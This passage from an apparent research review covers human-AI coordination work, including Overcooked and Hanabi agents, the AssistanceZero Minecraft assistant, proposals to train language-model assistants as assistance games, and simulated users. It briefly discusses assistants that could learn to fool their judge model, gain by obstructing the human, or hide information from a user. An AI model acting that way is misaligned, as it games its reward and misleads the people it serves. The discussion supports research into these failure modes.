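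The list was good enough in this kitchen. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 278, while three other agents trained on varied partners scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues also tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. In Distant Tomato, only the new agent ever added more tomatoes to a tomato soup that a person had started, although it sometimes spoiled the soup with an onion. It also did about as well as the others with people who preferred onions. Volunteers who first played freely, without trying for a high score, rated it the most helpful.

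However, the new agent still maximised the ordinary score. It helped with tomato soup because tomato soup also earns points. One of the scripted partners in Coordination Ring kept leaving dishes on the counters, and the new agent's team scored higher with this partner than the other agents' teams did. The agent had learned to predict and work around this behaviour, but if a person wanted dishes on the counters, it would have no reason to put one there.

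For an assistant whose users have different goals, the last step would have to change so that the assistant receives its partner's hidden reward in training without being told the weights. This would make the training an assistance game.

### One agent, many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran essentially the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Instead of varying the partner, they varied the kitchen. If U(P, R; m) is the score of partner P and agent R in kitchen m, the two approaches maximise different averages:

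- fictitious co-play: the average of U(P, R; m) over partners P, in one kitchen m
- cross-environment cooperation: the average of U(R, R; m) over kitchens m, always with a copy as partner

Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls from one of the five original layouts, places the pots, onions, dishes and serving counters at random, and rotates the result. The researchers kept the five original kitchens out of training and tested the agent on those and on 100 newly generated ones. The test kitchens were partly familiar, since the agent had trained among the same walls with the equipment in other places.

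Agents trained in a single kitchen coped badly with even this much change. Fictitious co-play scored zero in all 100 generated kitchens, as did E3T, a self-play method that makes one partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. The cross-environment agents managed these kitchens with unfamiliar partners. In the five original kitchens, they also did better with unfamiliar AI partners than agents trained there did.

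Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. Fictitious co-play and E3T had trained in these kitchens, while the cross-environment agent had never seen them. The cross-environment agent scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play (p < .001) but lower than E3T. People still rated the cross-environment agents as better partners, and they rated a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen significantly above E3T (p < .01). That extra practice made the agent worse in other new kitchens.

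The cross-environment agent also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way, because this works in almost any kitchen, whereas a rule such as "always walk clockwise" works in only some. They also suspect that the agent scored lower when it gave way to people who were following a poor plan. Through self-play, the agent learned at least one habit that suits people without using any human data, which is close to what Carroll and colleagues had hoped for.

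But every kitchen used the same reward. The agent could use its skills in a new kitchen, where its partner still wanted to make as many onion soups as possible. An assistant that works equally well in unfamiliar software or an unfamiliar office has made the same kind of progress, but it may still misjudge what its user is trying to do there.

### Conventions that survive variety

A later study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on whether training in varied environments is enough to prepare agents for new partners. It used a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Cross-environment agents, trained with the goals in many different positions, did well with a familiar partner even when the goals were in new places, but did much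 worse with an unfamiliar partner. Each agent had evidently formed a private convention that worked across all the positions it had trained on.

Jha and colleagues had found no such problem in a similar small game where two agents had to reach different squares, possibly because agents can separate by keeping out of each other's way but have to agree on a place to meet.

Cross-environment agents developed private conventions in the kitchens too. When Zhang and colleagues compared several of them in the same situation, holding an onion in the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise and others counterclockwise. The same disagreement caused problems for self-play agents in 2019, and billions of training steps in varied kitchens hadn't removed it.

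The researchers' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), varies both the kitchen and the partner. They first train several agents by cross-environment self-play and keep copies from early, middle and late in training. They then freeze these copies to serve as partners and train a new agent to maximise the average of U(P, R; m) over both partners and kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game. To do that well, it has to predict what its partner will do next, so it acquires a rough model of its partners. When trained without this prediction task, it coordinated clearly worse with unfamiliar AI agents.

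Zhang and colleagues kept the five original kitchens and 100 generated ones out of training, as Jha and colleagues had. They recruited 73 people and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one game with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than the cross-environment agent and the four agents trained in the test kitchen. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

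The size of the improvement over earlier work is harder to judge, because the study left out E3T, which had outscored the cross-environment agent in the previous study. The two studies show how much variety can achieve, but neither tested a clone-trained agent with people, so they leave open whether good human data would improve an agent further.

The experiments also leave open which kind of variety matters. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool acted in the same situation, with higher scores meaning more variety. CECP's partners averaged 0.30 and those from Sarkar and colleagues' method averaged 0.43, yet CECP did better. A more varied pool in one kitchen evidently helped less than CECP's combination of varied kitchens, moderately varied partners and practice at prediction.

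CECP predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had trained on no human games. Its internal state also contained an estimate of how well trained its partner was, and with people this estimate loosely matched their reported experience of *Overcooked*. In one situation, it chose the most efficient pot if its partner seemed skilled, and otherwise finished the soup that needed only one more onion. A general assistant could use a similar estimate to help beginners more than it helps experts. But Zhang and colleagues found that the estimate captured broad skill and not a partner's particular intentions, and two equally skilled users may want different things.

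### A test in Hanabi with limited human data

An agent in a kitchen game can see its partner coming and step aside, but in Hanabi it has to know what a hint means, so practice with strangers who use invented codes may be of little use. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sets up a public contest that can test this. Entrants build an agent to play with simulated people and receive only a small sample of human games to learn from.

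The simulated people come from a much larger collection: 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi community. Dizdarević and colleagues first trained clones on these games. The clones often fell apart in positions they hadn't seen, and the two-player ones scored zero in between 11% and 18% of games with a copy. The researchers then improved them by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. Training minimised

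(1 − λ) · (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ · KL(clone ‖ proxy)

where KL is the divergence between the clone's action probabilities and the improved proxy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The improved two-player proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. They predicted people's actions only slightly less well than the clones had, and gave hints about as often as people did.

Entrants don't receive the proxies or the full collection. They get 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games, about 2% of the total, and each registered agent plays the proxies 1,000 times over the internet. Dizdarević and colleagues provided the first results themselves. The maximum score is 25:

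| Agent | Human data used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Clone-trained | Small sample | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone improved by penalised reinforcement learning | Small sample | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | Written description of conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
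| Clone alone | Small sample | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Clone-trained, for comparison | Full collection | 22.6 | 18.8 |

With two players, fictitious co-play scored well below the clone-trained agent, although it had outscored that agent in the kitchen game. Its 144 training partners had all invented their own meanings for hints, and people apparently use few of those meanings. This result comes from a single training run. With three players, where the small sample contained fewer games, the two agents scored about the same.

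Off-belief learning, which builds on the literal content of hints, did best of the two-player entries without relying on human data or varied partners. Strangers seem able to share literal meaning without having learned from each other.

Human data still helped when there was enough of it. Using the full collection instead of the small sample raised the clone-trained agent's score from 19.4 to 22.6 with two players and from 11.9 to 18.8 with three. The higher scores are somewhat inflated because the clone used to train the agent and the proxies used to test it learned from the same games. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods can't make good use of a small human dataset.

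The language model's results are more tentative, since it played only 100 games in each setting and is now old. A written description of the community's conventions raised its average score in two-player games from 5.4 to 9.9, but made almost no difference in three-player games.

No live person took part in these tests, and the researchers list testing with people as future work. The proxies also learned one community's conventions, so an agent that does well with them might confuse a casual player.

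Every Hanabi player, human or simulated, has the same goal of scoring 25 points, so the game doesn't test whether an agent can work out what its partner wants. An assistant can probably learn from human data what people usually mean by "tidy up this report", but it also has to work out whether this user wants the typing errors fixed or the argument rewritten.

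## An assistance game with a very large space of goals

Most earlier assistance games used small grids with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in *Minecraft* without knowing what the house should look like. Their method, AssistanceZero, is the main test so far of whether assistance games can work at scale.

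### The building game

*Minecraft* players build things out of cube-shaped blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a fast simulation of the game, with a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and ten types of block, including air. At each timestep, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and the supply of blocks is unlimited. The human sees the goal as a transparent blueprint laid over the site. The assistant sees only the site and what the human does there, and the two can't talk.

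The goals are houses from an earlier project in which people built whatever houses they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of these houses out of training and tested the assistant only on those.

Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current structure s into the goal house θ. Both players receive the reduction in this distance:

r = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

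A correct action therefore earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

Houses are regular, so the problem is easier than the number of goals makes it sound. Someone who has laid three blocks of a straight wall will probably lay a fourth. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require very little knowledge of the house, while the final decorations require a lot.

### Why standard reinforcement learning did almost nothing

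Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. The assistant trained with a model that imitated human builders. Alone, this model completed an average of 70.8% of a house with 200 place and break actions. With the PPO assistant, it completed 71.6% with 203 actions, and the assistant's contribution was 0.0%.

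PPO easily built houses when it could see the goal. When the goal is hidden, placing a block that is correct with probability p gives an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 50%. An assistant that hasn't yet learned to infer the human's goal will rarely be more than 50% sure of a block, so it does better by doing nothing. But it then gets little experience of when building would increase the reward. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, which makes it harder for the assistant to tell whether its own actions helped.

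Laidlaw and colleagues raised the assistant's contribution to 7.2% by rewarding it only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. They warn that the first change could be dangerous, since such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from placing blocks.

### Separating prediction from planning

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with search. AlphaZero tries out sequences of moves in simulation, which requires knowing what position each move leads to and what it earns. A building assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden house. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to predict both. Given the history of the session so far, the network produces four outputs:

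- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- for each location, the probability of each type of block in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human could take next

The assistant uses these in a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures one path at a time:

1. At history h, choose the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average return found so far, π is the network's probability for the action, N(h) is the number of choices already made at this history, and N(h, a) is how many of them were a. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried.
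2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
4. Continue from the resulting history until the search reaches one it hasn't seen. Use the network's estimate of future reward there, and update Q for every action along the path.

During training, the assistant runs 100 of these simulations before each action. The network then learns to choose the actions the search chose most often and to predict the rewards that followed. Because the training sessions are simulated, the network's predictions of the house and the human's next move can also be corrected against the true house and the move the human actually made.

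The goal prediction serves as the belief b(θ) in the formal theory. No computer could store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, but storing a probability for each of ten block types at 1,100 locations takes only 11,000 numbers. Although these can't express a belief such as "the walls are all brick or all stone", they are enough to estimate the next reward, because the reward is a sum over blocks and the network revises its prediction after every simulated human action.

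With the same clone as its partner, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house. Together they completed 79.8% of it, and the clone needed only 158 actions. In a smaller test, an assistant without memory of the session contributed nothing because it couldn't accumulate evidence about the house. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the benefit came from how the network had learned rather than from extra computation during the session.

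### Eight models of a builder

The assistant practises with a simulated human, so its predictions can only be as good as that simulation. To find a good simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. The person built alone in half of the sessions, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

The paper compared eight human models. Two were trained to maximise the reward without using the recordings, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model included some randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Three others were clones, one trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both. The last three used piKL, which adds search to a clone.

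The measure of prediction is cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the action the person actually took. Lower is better. The table also shows how much of a house each model built alone:

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
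| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Clone, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | | | 42% | 95% |

Assuming natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 2 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 14%, compared with about 0.1% for AlphaZero and 0.0005% for PPO. PPO's predictions were worse than a uniform guess over the game's roughly 20,000 possible actions. Both reward-maximising models also built far faster than people.

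The clones had the opposite problem. They predicted single actions well but built too little, probably because their errors accumulated. Once a clone misplaces a block, it is in a situation that the recordings don't cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

### The piKL rule

piKL comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, who wanted programs that play games well but in a human way. As Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, state the rule, the probability of an action is

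P(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the clone's probability of taking action a, Q(a) is the value that search assigns to that action, and λ sets how closely the result follows the clone.

Suppose a builder is halfway through a wall. The clone gives a 30% chance that she adds the next block (worth 1), a 60% chance that she walks round to look at the wall (worth 0) and a 10% chance that she breaks a correct block (worth −1). With λ = 1, the three weights are 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82, 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 and 0.1/e ≈ 0.04. Dividing each by their sum gives the middle row of this table:

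| λ | Adds the block | Walks round | Breaks a correct block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| 1 | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

A large λ leaves the clone almost unchanged, and a small one turns it into a reward maximiser. With an intermediate λ, the builder makes fewer serious mistakes but keeps many of her habits. If two actions have the same value, the rule preserves the ratio between their probabilities in the clone. This is useful for conventions, because when clockwise and anticlockwise are equally good, the human data determines how likely each is. If the clone gives every action the same probability, the rule reduces to Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/λ.

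The rule gives the best possible trade between reward and similarity to the clone. For any policy π, let Z = Σ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ P)

The left side is the expected value minus a penalty for departing from the clone. Only the last term on the right depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π = P.

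Laidlaw and colleagues ran tree search with the clone's probabilities in place of π in the search rule, rather than computing this formula directly. This approximately solves a similar problem with the two policies in the KL term swapped, and the constant c in the search rule plays the role of λ. According to Jacob and colleagues, the exact form of the penalty wasn't critical in their games.

In chess, adding search to a clone of strong players raised its accuracy at predicting their moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. In the building game, search didn't improve prediction, and the piKL model trained on all the data had a slightly higher cross-entropy than the corresponding clone. Search did improve the pace, with the model building 44% of a house in five minutes, close to the human 42%. That closeness is partly a result of tuning, because Laidlaw and colleagues set c to 30 partly on the basis of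 pace. The model built 60% with c at 10 and 36% with c at 50.

The piKL model has another weakness as a model of a person with an assistant. Some of its behavior is learned from people who had help, but its search assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so its plans don't account for what the assistant is about to build.

Hanabi provides separate evidence that piKL helps agents work with real people. Hu and colleagues used several values of λ to simulate players of different strengths, trained an agent to play with them, and applied the same kind of penalty to the agent. The agent outscored human experts when paired with a varied group of people, and it outscored an agent trained only as the best response to a clone when paired with experts.

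### Training with one human model, testing with another

For each of the eight human models, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant and tested it with all eight for 100 sessions per pairing. In most pairings the assistant reduced the human model's work without reducing how much of the house got built. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst.

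This agrees with the kitchen experiments, where agents that expected an optimal partner did badly with a slower one. The clones predicted people's individual actions slightly better than the piKL models did, but assistants trained with the clones were worse, so accuracy in predicting individual actions is a poor guide to choosing a training partner.

But six of the eight test partners came from the same 18 recordings, so an assistant trained with piKL was mostly tested with partners similar to the one it trained with. Carroll and colleagues had at least used separate recordings for the training clone and the testing clone. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested only one AssistanceZero assistant with people, the one trained with the piKL model that used all the data. We therefore don't know how much worse real builders would do with an assistant trained with a reward-maximising human model. That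 comparison would be the most direct test of how much the human model matters.

### Results in simulation and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues mainly compared their assistant with ones trained the way developers train language models. To imitate pretraining, they had a clone build 10,000 houses, removed the blueprints from the records, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. The resulting assistant acts when it is confident about what the person will do next, much like a code-completion tool. They then fine-tuned it to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions, trying 540 combinations of training settings.

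These are the results over 1,000 sessions with the piKL human model:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human model about 65 actions, while the other two saved four or five. Testing it with the same human model it had trained with gave it an advantage, so the study with people is the more important test.

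Sixteen participants each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each of three assistants. The assistants were the fine-tuned one, AssistanceZero and a human expert, Micah Carroll, who led the kitchen study. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. The 90% confidence intervals were about 0.3 to 0.5 either way, so the gap between the two AI assistants is clear despite the small sample.

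People also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05 on a one-sided test). Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. The person didn't have to be trying to teach it, because they would have removed the wrong blocks anyway to finish the house.

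### How far the result reaches

The study shows that an assistant can be useful while uncertain about a very complicated goal, and that 18 recordings can be enough to train one that helps real people. It provides weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the methods developers use now.

One reason is the lack of a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the method's usual practice of having raters compare single responses doesn't suit this game. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater can't easily say whether a step left is better than a step up. That is a fair point about single actions, but raters could have compared longer stretches of play.

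The imitation assistant also had very little data to imitate, because an expert had helped in only nine sessions. AssistanceZero practised with a simulated human for about eight million timesteps. The method can turn a few recordings into that much practice, which is an advantage, but a company with millions of recorded conversations needs this less.

Success required a new algorithm as well as the assistance-game framework. Assistants trained with PPO in the same game, with the correct shared reward, were useless.

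The game also made goals unusually easy for the assistant to learn. Training and test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant began with a good idea of what people build. A program could score every block exactly. Participants had a complete blueprint before they started, whereas someone who asks for help with a report may not know what they want until they see a draft.

### The proposal for language models

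Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using assistance games instead of reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language-model assistants. Each part of the building game has a counterpart:

| Part | Building game | Language-model version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Moving, placing and breaking blocks | Chat messages |
| Goals | Houses that people built | Written descriptions of tasks people might want done |
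| Human model | A clone with search | A language model prompted to act as a user, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats |
| Reward | Exact count of correct actions | Another language model's verdict on whether the task is done |

For programming, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, some of them hidden from the user.

They expect two benefits. First, the reward depends on the whole conversation, so a question that delays the answer can still increase the reward if it improves the final result. Second, an assistant gains nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge has access to the task and can detect that it isn't done. With hidden tests, fixing bugs that the user would never notice can also increase the reward.

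A language model now supplies the human's behaviour and, outside programming, the reward, so the most certain parts of the building game become the least certain. The assistant may learn to fool the model that judges it, even if it has no reason to fool the user. Suh and colleagues found that training over whole conversations consistently matched or beat training on single replies only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like.

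### Attempts to carry it out

Gensyn, a company that runs a network for distributed machine learning, made the most literal attempts. *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a *Minecraft* assistant that follows the AssistanceZero design and retrains on recordings of its user. *Introducing CodeAssist* applies the idea to short programming exercises. A fixed language model writes the code, and a small trainable model decides when and how to help, learning from which lines the user keeps or deletes. Neither announcement reports measurements of how well the assistant worked, and Gensyn now lists both products as no longer actively maintained.

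Academic researchers have focused on getting assistants to ask questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which the user's intent is hidden and the reward for meeting it comes only at the end. The assistant plans with an internal model of the user that deliberately differs from the simulator used to test it, so it doesn't have the unrealistic advantage of knowing exactly how the test user will behave.

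*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) is close to the original proposal. It starts with a complete description of a task, withholds parts of it, and trains the assistant to recover what is missing within a limited number of exchanges. It then tests the assistant with people and measures the burden on the user as well as the quality of the result. Measuring the burden matters because an assistant that is not penalized for asking questions in training may learn to ask too many.

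*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) casts doubt on using a separate judge. Small assistants met more of the requirements on a checklist when their training reward came directly from the simulated user rather than from a separate judge, and the training took much less computation. But Laidlaw and colleagues relied on a separate judge to make fooling the user pointless. If the simulated user also gives the reward, an assistant may again be rewarded for merely looking successful.

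### Objections to the framework

The claim that assistance games remove incentives to deceive needs qualifying, even when the reward is correct. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the players may not see everything, the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even if the human plays optimally. This still serves the human's goal, because the two share a reward, but a user who found the assistant hiding information would have trouble telling the interference from deception. The problem didn't arise in the building game because both players could see the whole site, but it could arise with a programming assistant, which may see files and error messages that its user never opens.

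AssistanceZero is also not guaranteed to find the best policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* notes its good experimental results but describes learning to play such games with provable optimality as an open problem.

Another approach tries to avoid inferring detailed goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) replaces the person's reward with empowerment, which is roughly how much influence a person's actions have over what happens next. The assistant completes the obvious, general parts of a task and leaves the rest to the human. In the building game, this might mean digging the foundation and leaving the decorations alone. This approach relies less on the human model, but it gives up help that depends on knowing what this particular person wants.

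A more basic difficulty is inner alignment, which Shah thought assistance games might leave unsolved. Many different networks could behave equally well in training, but only some would remain uncertain about what a user wants in new situations. AssistanceZero at least predicts the goal explicitly, so a developer can inspect how sure the assistant is about each block. Yet it worked just as well when its policy chose actions without search, so good performance didn't depend on using that prediction at each step. A language model trained as proposed might have no such output, in which case its developers would have to judge from its behaviour whether it was still unsure.

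## Language-model assistants trained and tested on simulated users

A language-model version of the assistance game needs a simulated user, and the easiest way to get one is to prompt a language model to play the part. Many developers already do this to train and test assistants, because it takes little or no data from people. But the model that plays the user has usually gone through the same kind of training as the assistant, so the assistant works with a partner much like itself, which brings back the optimal-partner assumption.

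### A customer who talks like an assistant

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people and language models play the same parts in customer-service conversations. In one, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and volunteered that it couldn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight.

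*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reviews several studies that found that models told to speak as someone else still write long, polite messages full of explanation and cooperate more than real users do. Tests that rely on simulated users therefore overestimate how well an agent performs.

A model playing the user can misread a reply or get a detail wrong, but it lacks many of the behaviours that make real people hard to help, such as vague requests and impatience. An assistant trained only with such a model may respond poorly when someone types just "make it better".

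### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh and colleagues tested how much this matters in training by changing only the simulator and keeping the starting assistant, the reward and the training method the same.

The simulated users were based on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short summary of what the person wanted, such as converting a website into a PDF. The user simulator received this summary, but not the assistant. The two exchanged messages for up to five rounds, and then two judge models, which also received the summary, scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning trained the assistant to raise that score over roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. This set-up resembles an assistance game, with the judges' scores in place of the user's true reward.

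All four simulators started from the same model, which has 14 billion parameters and belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family as the assistant:

- The plain role-player worked from a prompt alone. The prompt already told it to be vague at first, minimise effort and make occasional mistakes.
- The second role-player used the same prompt, but a real user's message opened the conversation.
- The third also began with a real message, and its prompt described a randomly chosen type of user, such as an impatient person or a careless typist.
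- The fine-tuned simulator learned to predict the user's next message from about 269,000 real conversations, including when the user would leave. It too began with a real message.

The fourth is a clone in the same sense as the cloned cooks in *Overcooked*. Like them, it tended to get stuck, so whenever it repeated its previous message, the researchers regenerated the message with more randomness.

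Suh and colleagues first tested the assistants without people. WildBench, a benchmark made from 1,024 other WildChat conversations, asks the assistant for the last reply in each and checks it against a list of about 11 requirements. The researchers also paired every assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with, including a second fine-tuned one that had learned from different conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The last three columns give the judges' scores in simulated conversations, out of 100:

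| Assistant's training partner | WildBench requirements met | With the plain role-player | With the fine-tuned simulator | With the second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player, real opening | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-player, varied users | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
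| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The four trained assistants score almost the same with the plain role-player. A developer who tested only with that partner would conclude that the choice of simulator doesn't matter. But their scores spread over nearly 10 points with the second fine-tuned simulator, which none of them had encountered before. Similarly, the self-play agents in the kitchen task looked excellent until they played with a different partner.

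The difference also grew as conversations went on. Assistants did worse in later rounds when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, and the one trained with the second role-player declined fastest. Scores stayed flat when the second role-player played the user, because its follow-up messages never became harder to handle.

Using real openings and varied users closed about half of the WildBench gap between the plain role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. That fits the kitchen experiments in which training with varied artificial partners prepared an agent for people, though here too the training used some human data.

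### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and worked on it for at least five rounds. In each round, two unnamed assistants replied side by side, and the person picked the better reply and continued from it.

The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, counting a tie as half a win (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player (53.4% to 61.1%).

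Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score with the role-player by 20 points, but people noticed no improvement. The fine-tuned simulator had a modest advantage. Participants often described the assistant trained with it as more personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long-winded when they wanted something brief.

Suh and colleagues suggest that testing an assistant with several simulators could stand in for testing it with people. Their own results give some reason for caution, because the assistant trained with the role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but not when people did. The judges in those tests also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may simply have learned to produce responses they score highly.

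The user study also left out the two better role-players. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 63.9% of comparisons against the one trained with the plain role-player, but only 58.5% against the one trained on varied users. If people's preference for it shrinks in the same way, a study of this size may not detect its lead over an assistant trained with a carefully designed role-player.

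### Writing, mathematics and code

Using writing as the task favoured the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it met more of the requirements than the assistant trained with the plain role-player, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-play and 10.2 in editing. The difference wasn't statistically significant in mathematics or coding.

Suh and colleagues think this is because those problems tend to have a correct answer, so success depends mostly on the assistant's skill. That explanation is plausible for a well-specified exercise, but WildBench fixes the whole conversation up to the last reply, so an assistant gets no credit for asking an earlier question that would have changed what the user wanted built. Success on a programming project with a vague brief might depend on the partner much more than these results suggest.

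Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without simulated users, by having it write single replies to real conversations, with the same judges. On WildBench, it beat all three assistants trained with role-players, winning between 57.3% and 63.0% of comparisons, and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator (49.3%, give or take 2.8 points). WildBench suits this method, since it also scores single replies to real conversations. In simulated conversations, the fine-tuned simulator's assistant was ahead by 0.9 to 2.2 points. A developer who has only a role-player might therefore do well to train directly on the real conversations, although nobody tested the single-reply assistant with people.

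### Do larger simulators help?

If role-players fail only because they aren't clever enough, a larger model should fix the problem. Suh and colleagues tried this with both kinds of simulator. The table gives the share of WildBench requirements that the resulting assistants met:

| Simulator | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned (Qwen2.5) | 60.7% | 61.5% | 64.8% |
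| Role-player with varied users (Qwen3) | Not tested | 57.5% | 59.2% |

The assistant trained with the largest fine-tuned simulator won 56.8% of comparisons against the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter version. But Suh and colleagues report no statistically significant gain from using larger role-playing models, and suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user.

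The contrast is less clear than that. The assistant trained with the larger Qwen3 role-player beat the one trained with the smaller in 53.3% of comparisons (±2.7 points), which just excludes a tie. The two gains, 6.8 and 3.3 points above an even split, are too close to separate reliably with these data. Larger role-players probably help a little, though the 32-billion-parameter one still produced a weaker assistant than the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator.

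Larger gains in a simulator's predictions didn't reliably produce larger gains in the assistant trained with it, either. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters improved the fine-tuned simulator's predictions of real messages the most but barely improved the assistant. Going to 32 billion improved the predictions only slightly but improved the assistant much more. The building game showed a similar mismatch.

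### 451 people take the customer's place

To study simulators used for testing, Zhou and colleagues worked with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop. The customer, normally played by a language model, gets written instructions, such as which flight to change and what to accept if that isn't possible. The agent can look up and alter records but has to follow company policy. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the right state.

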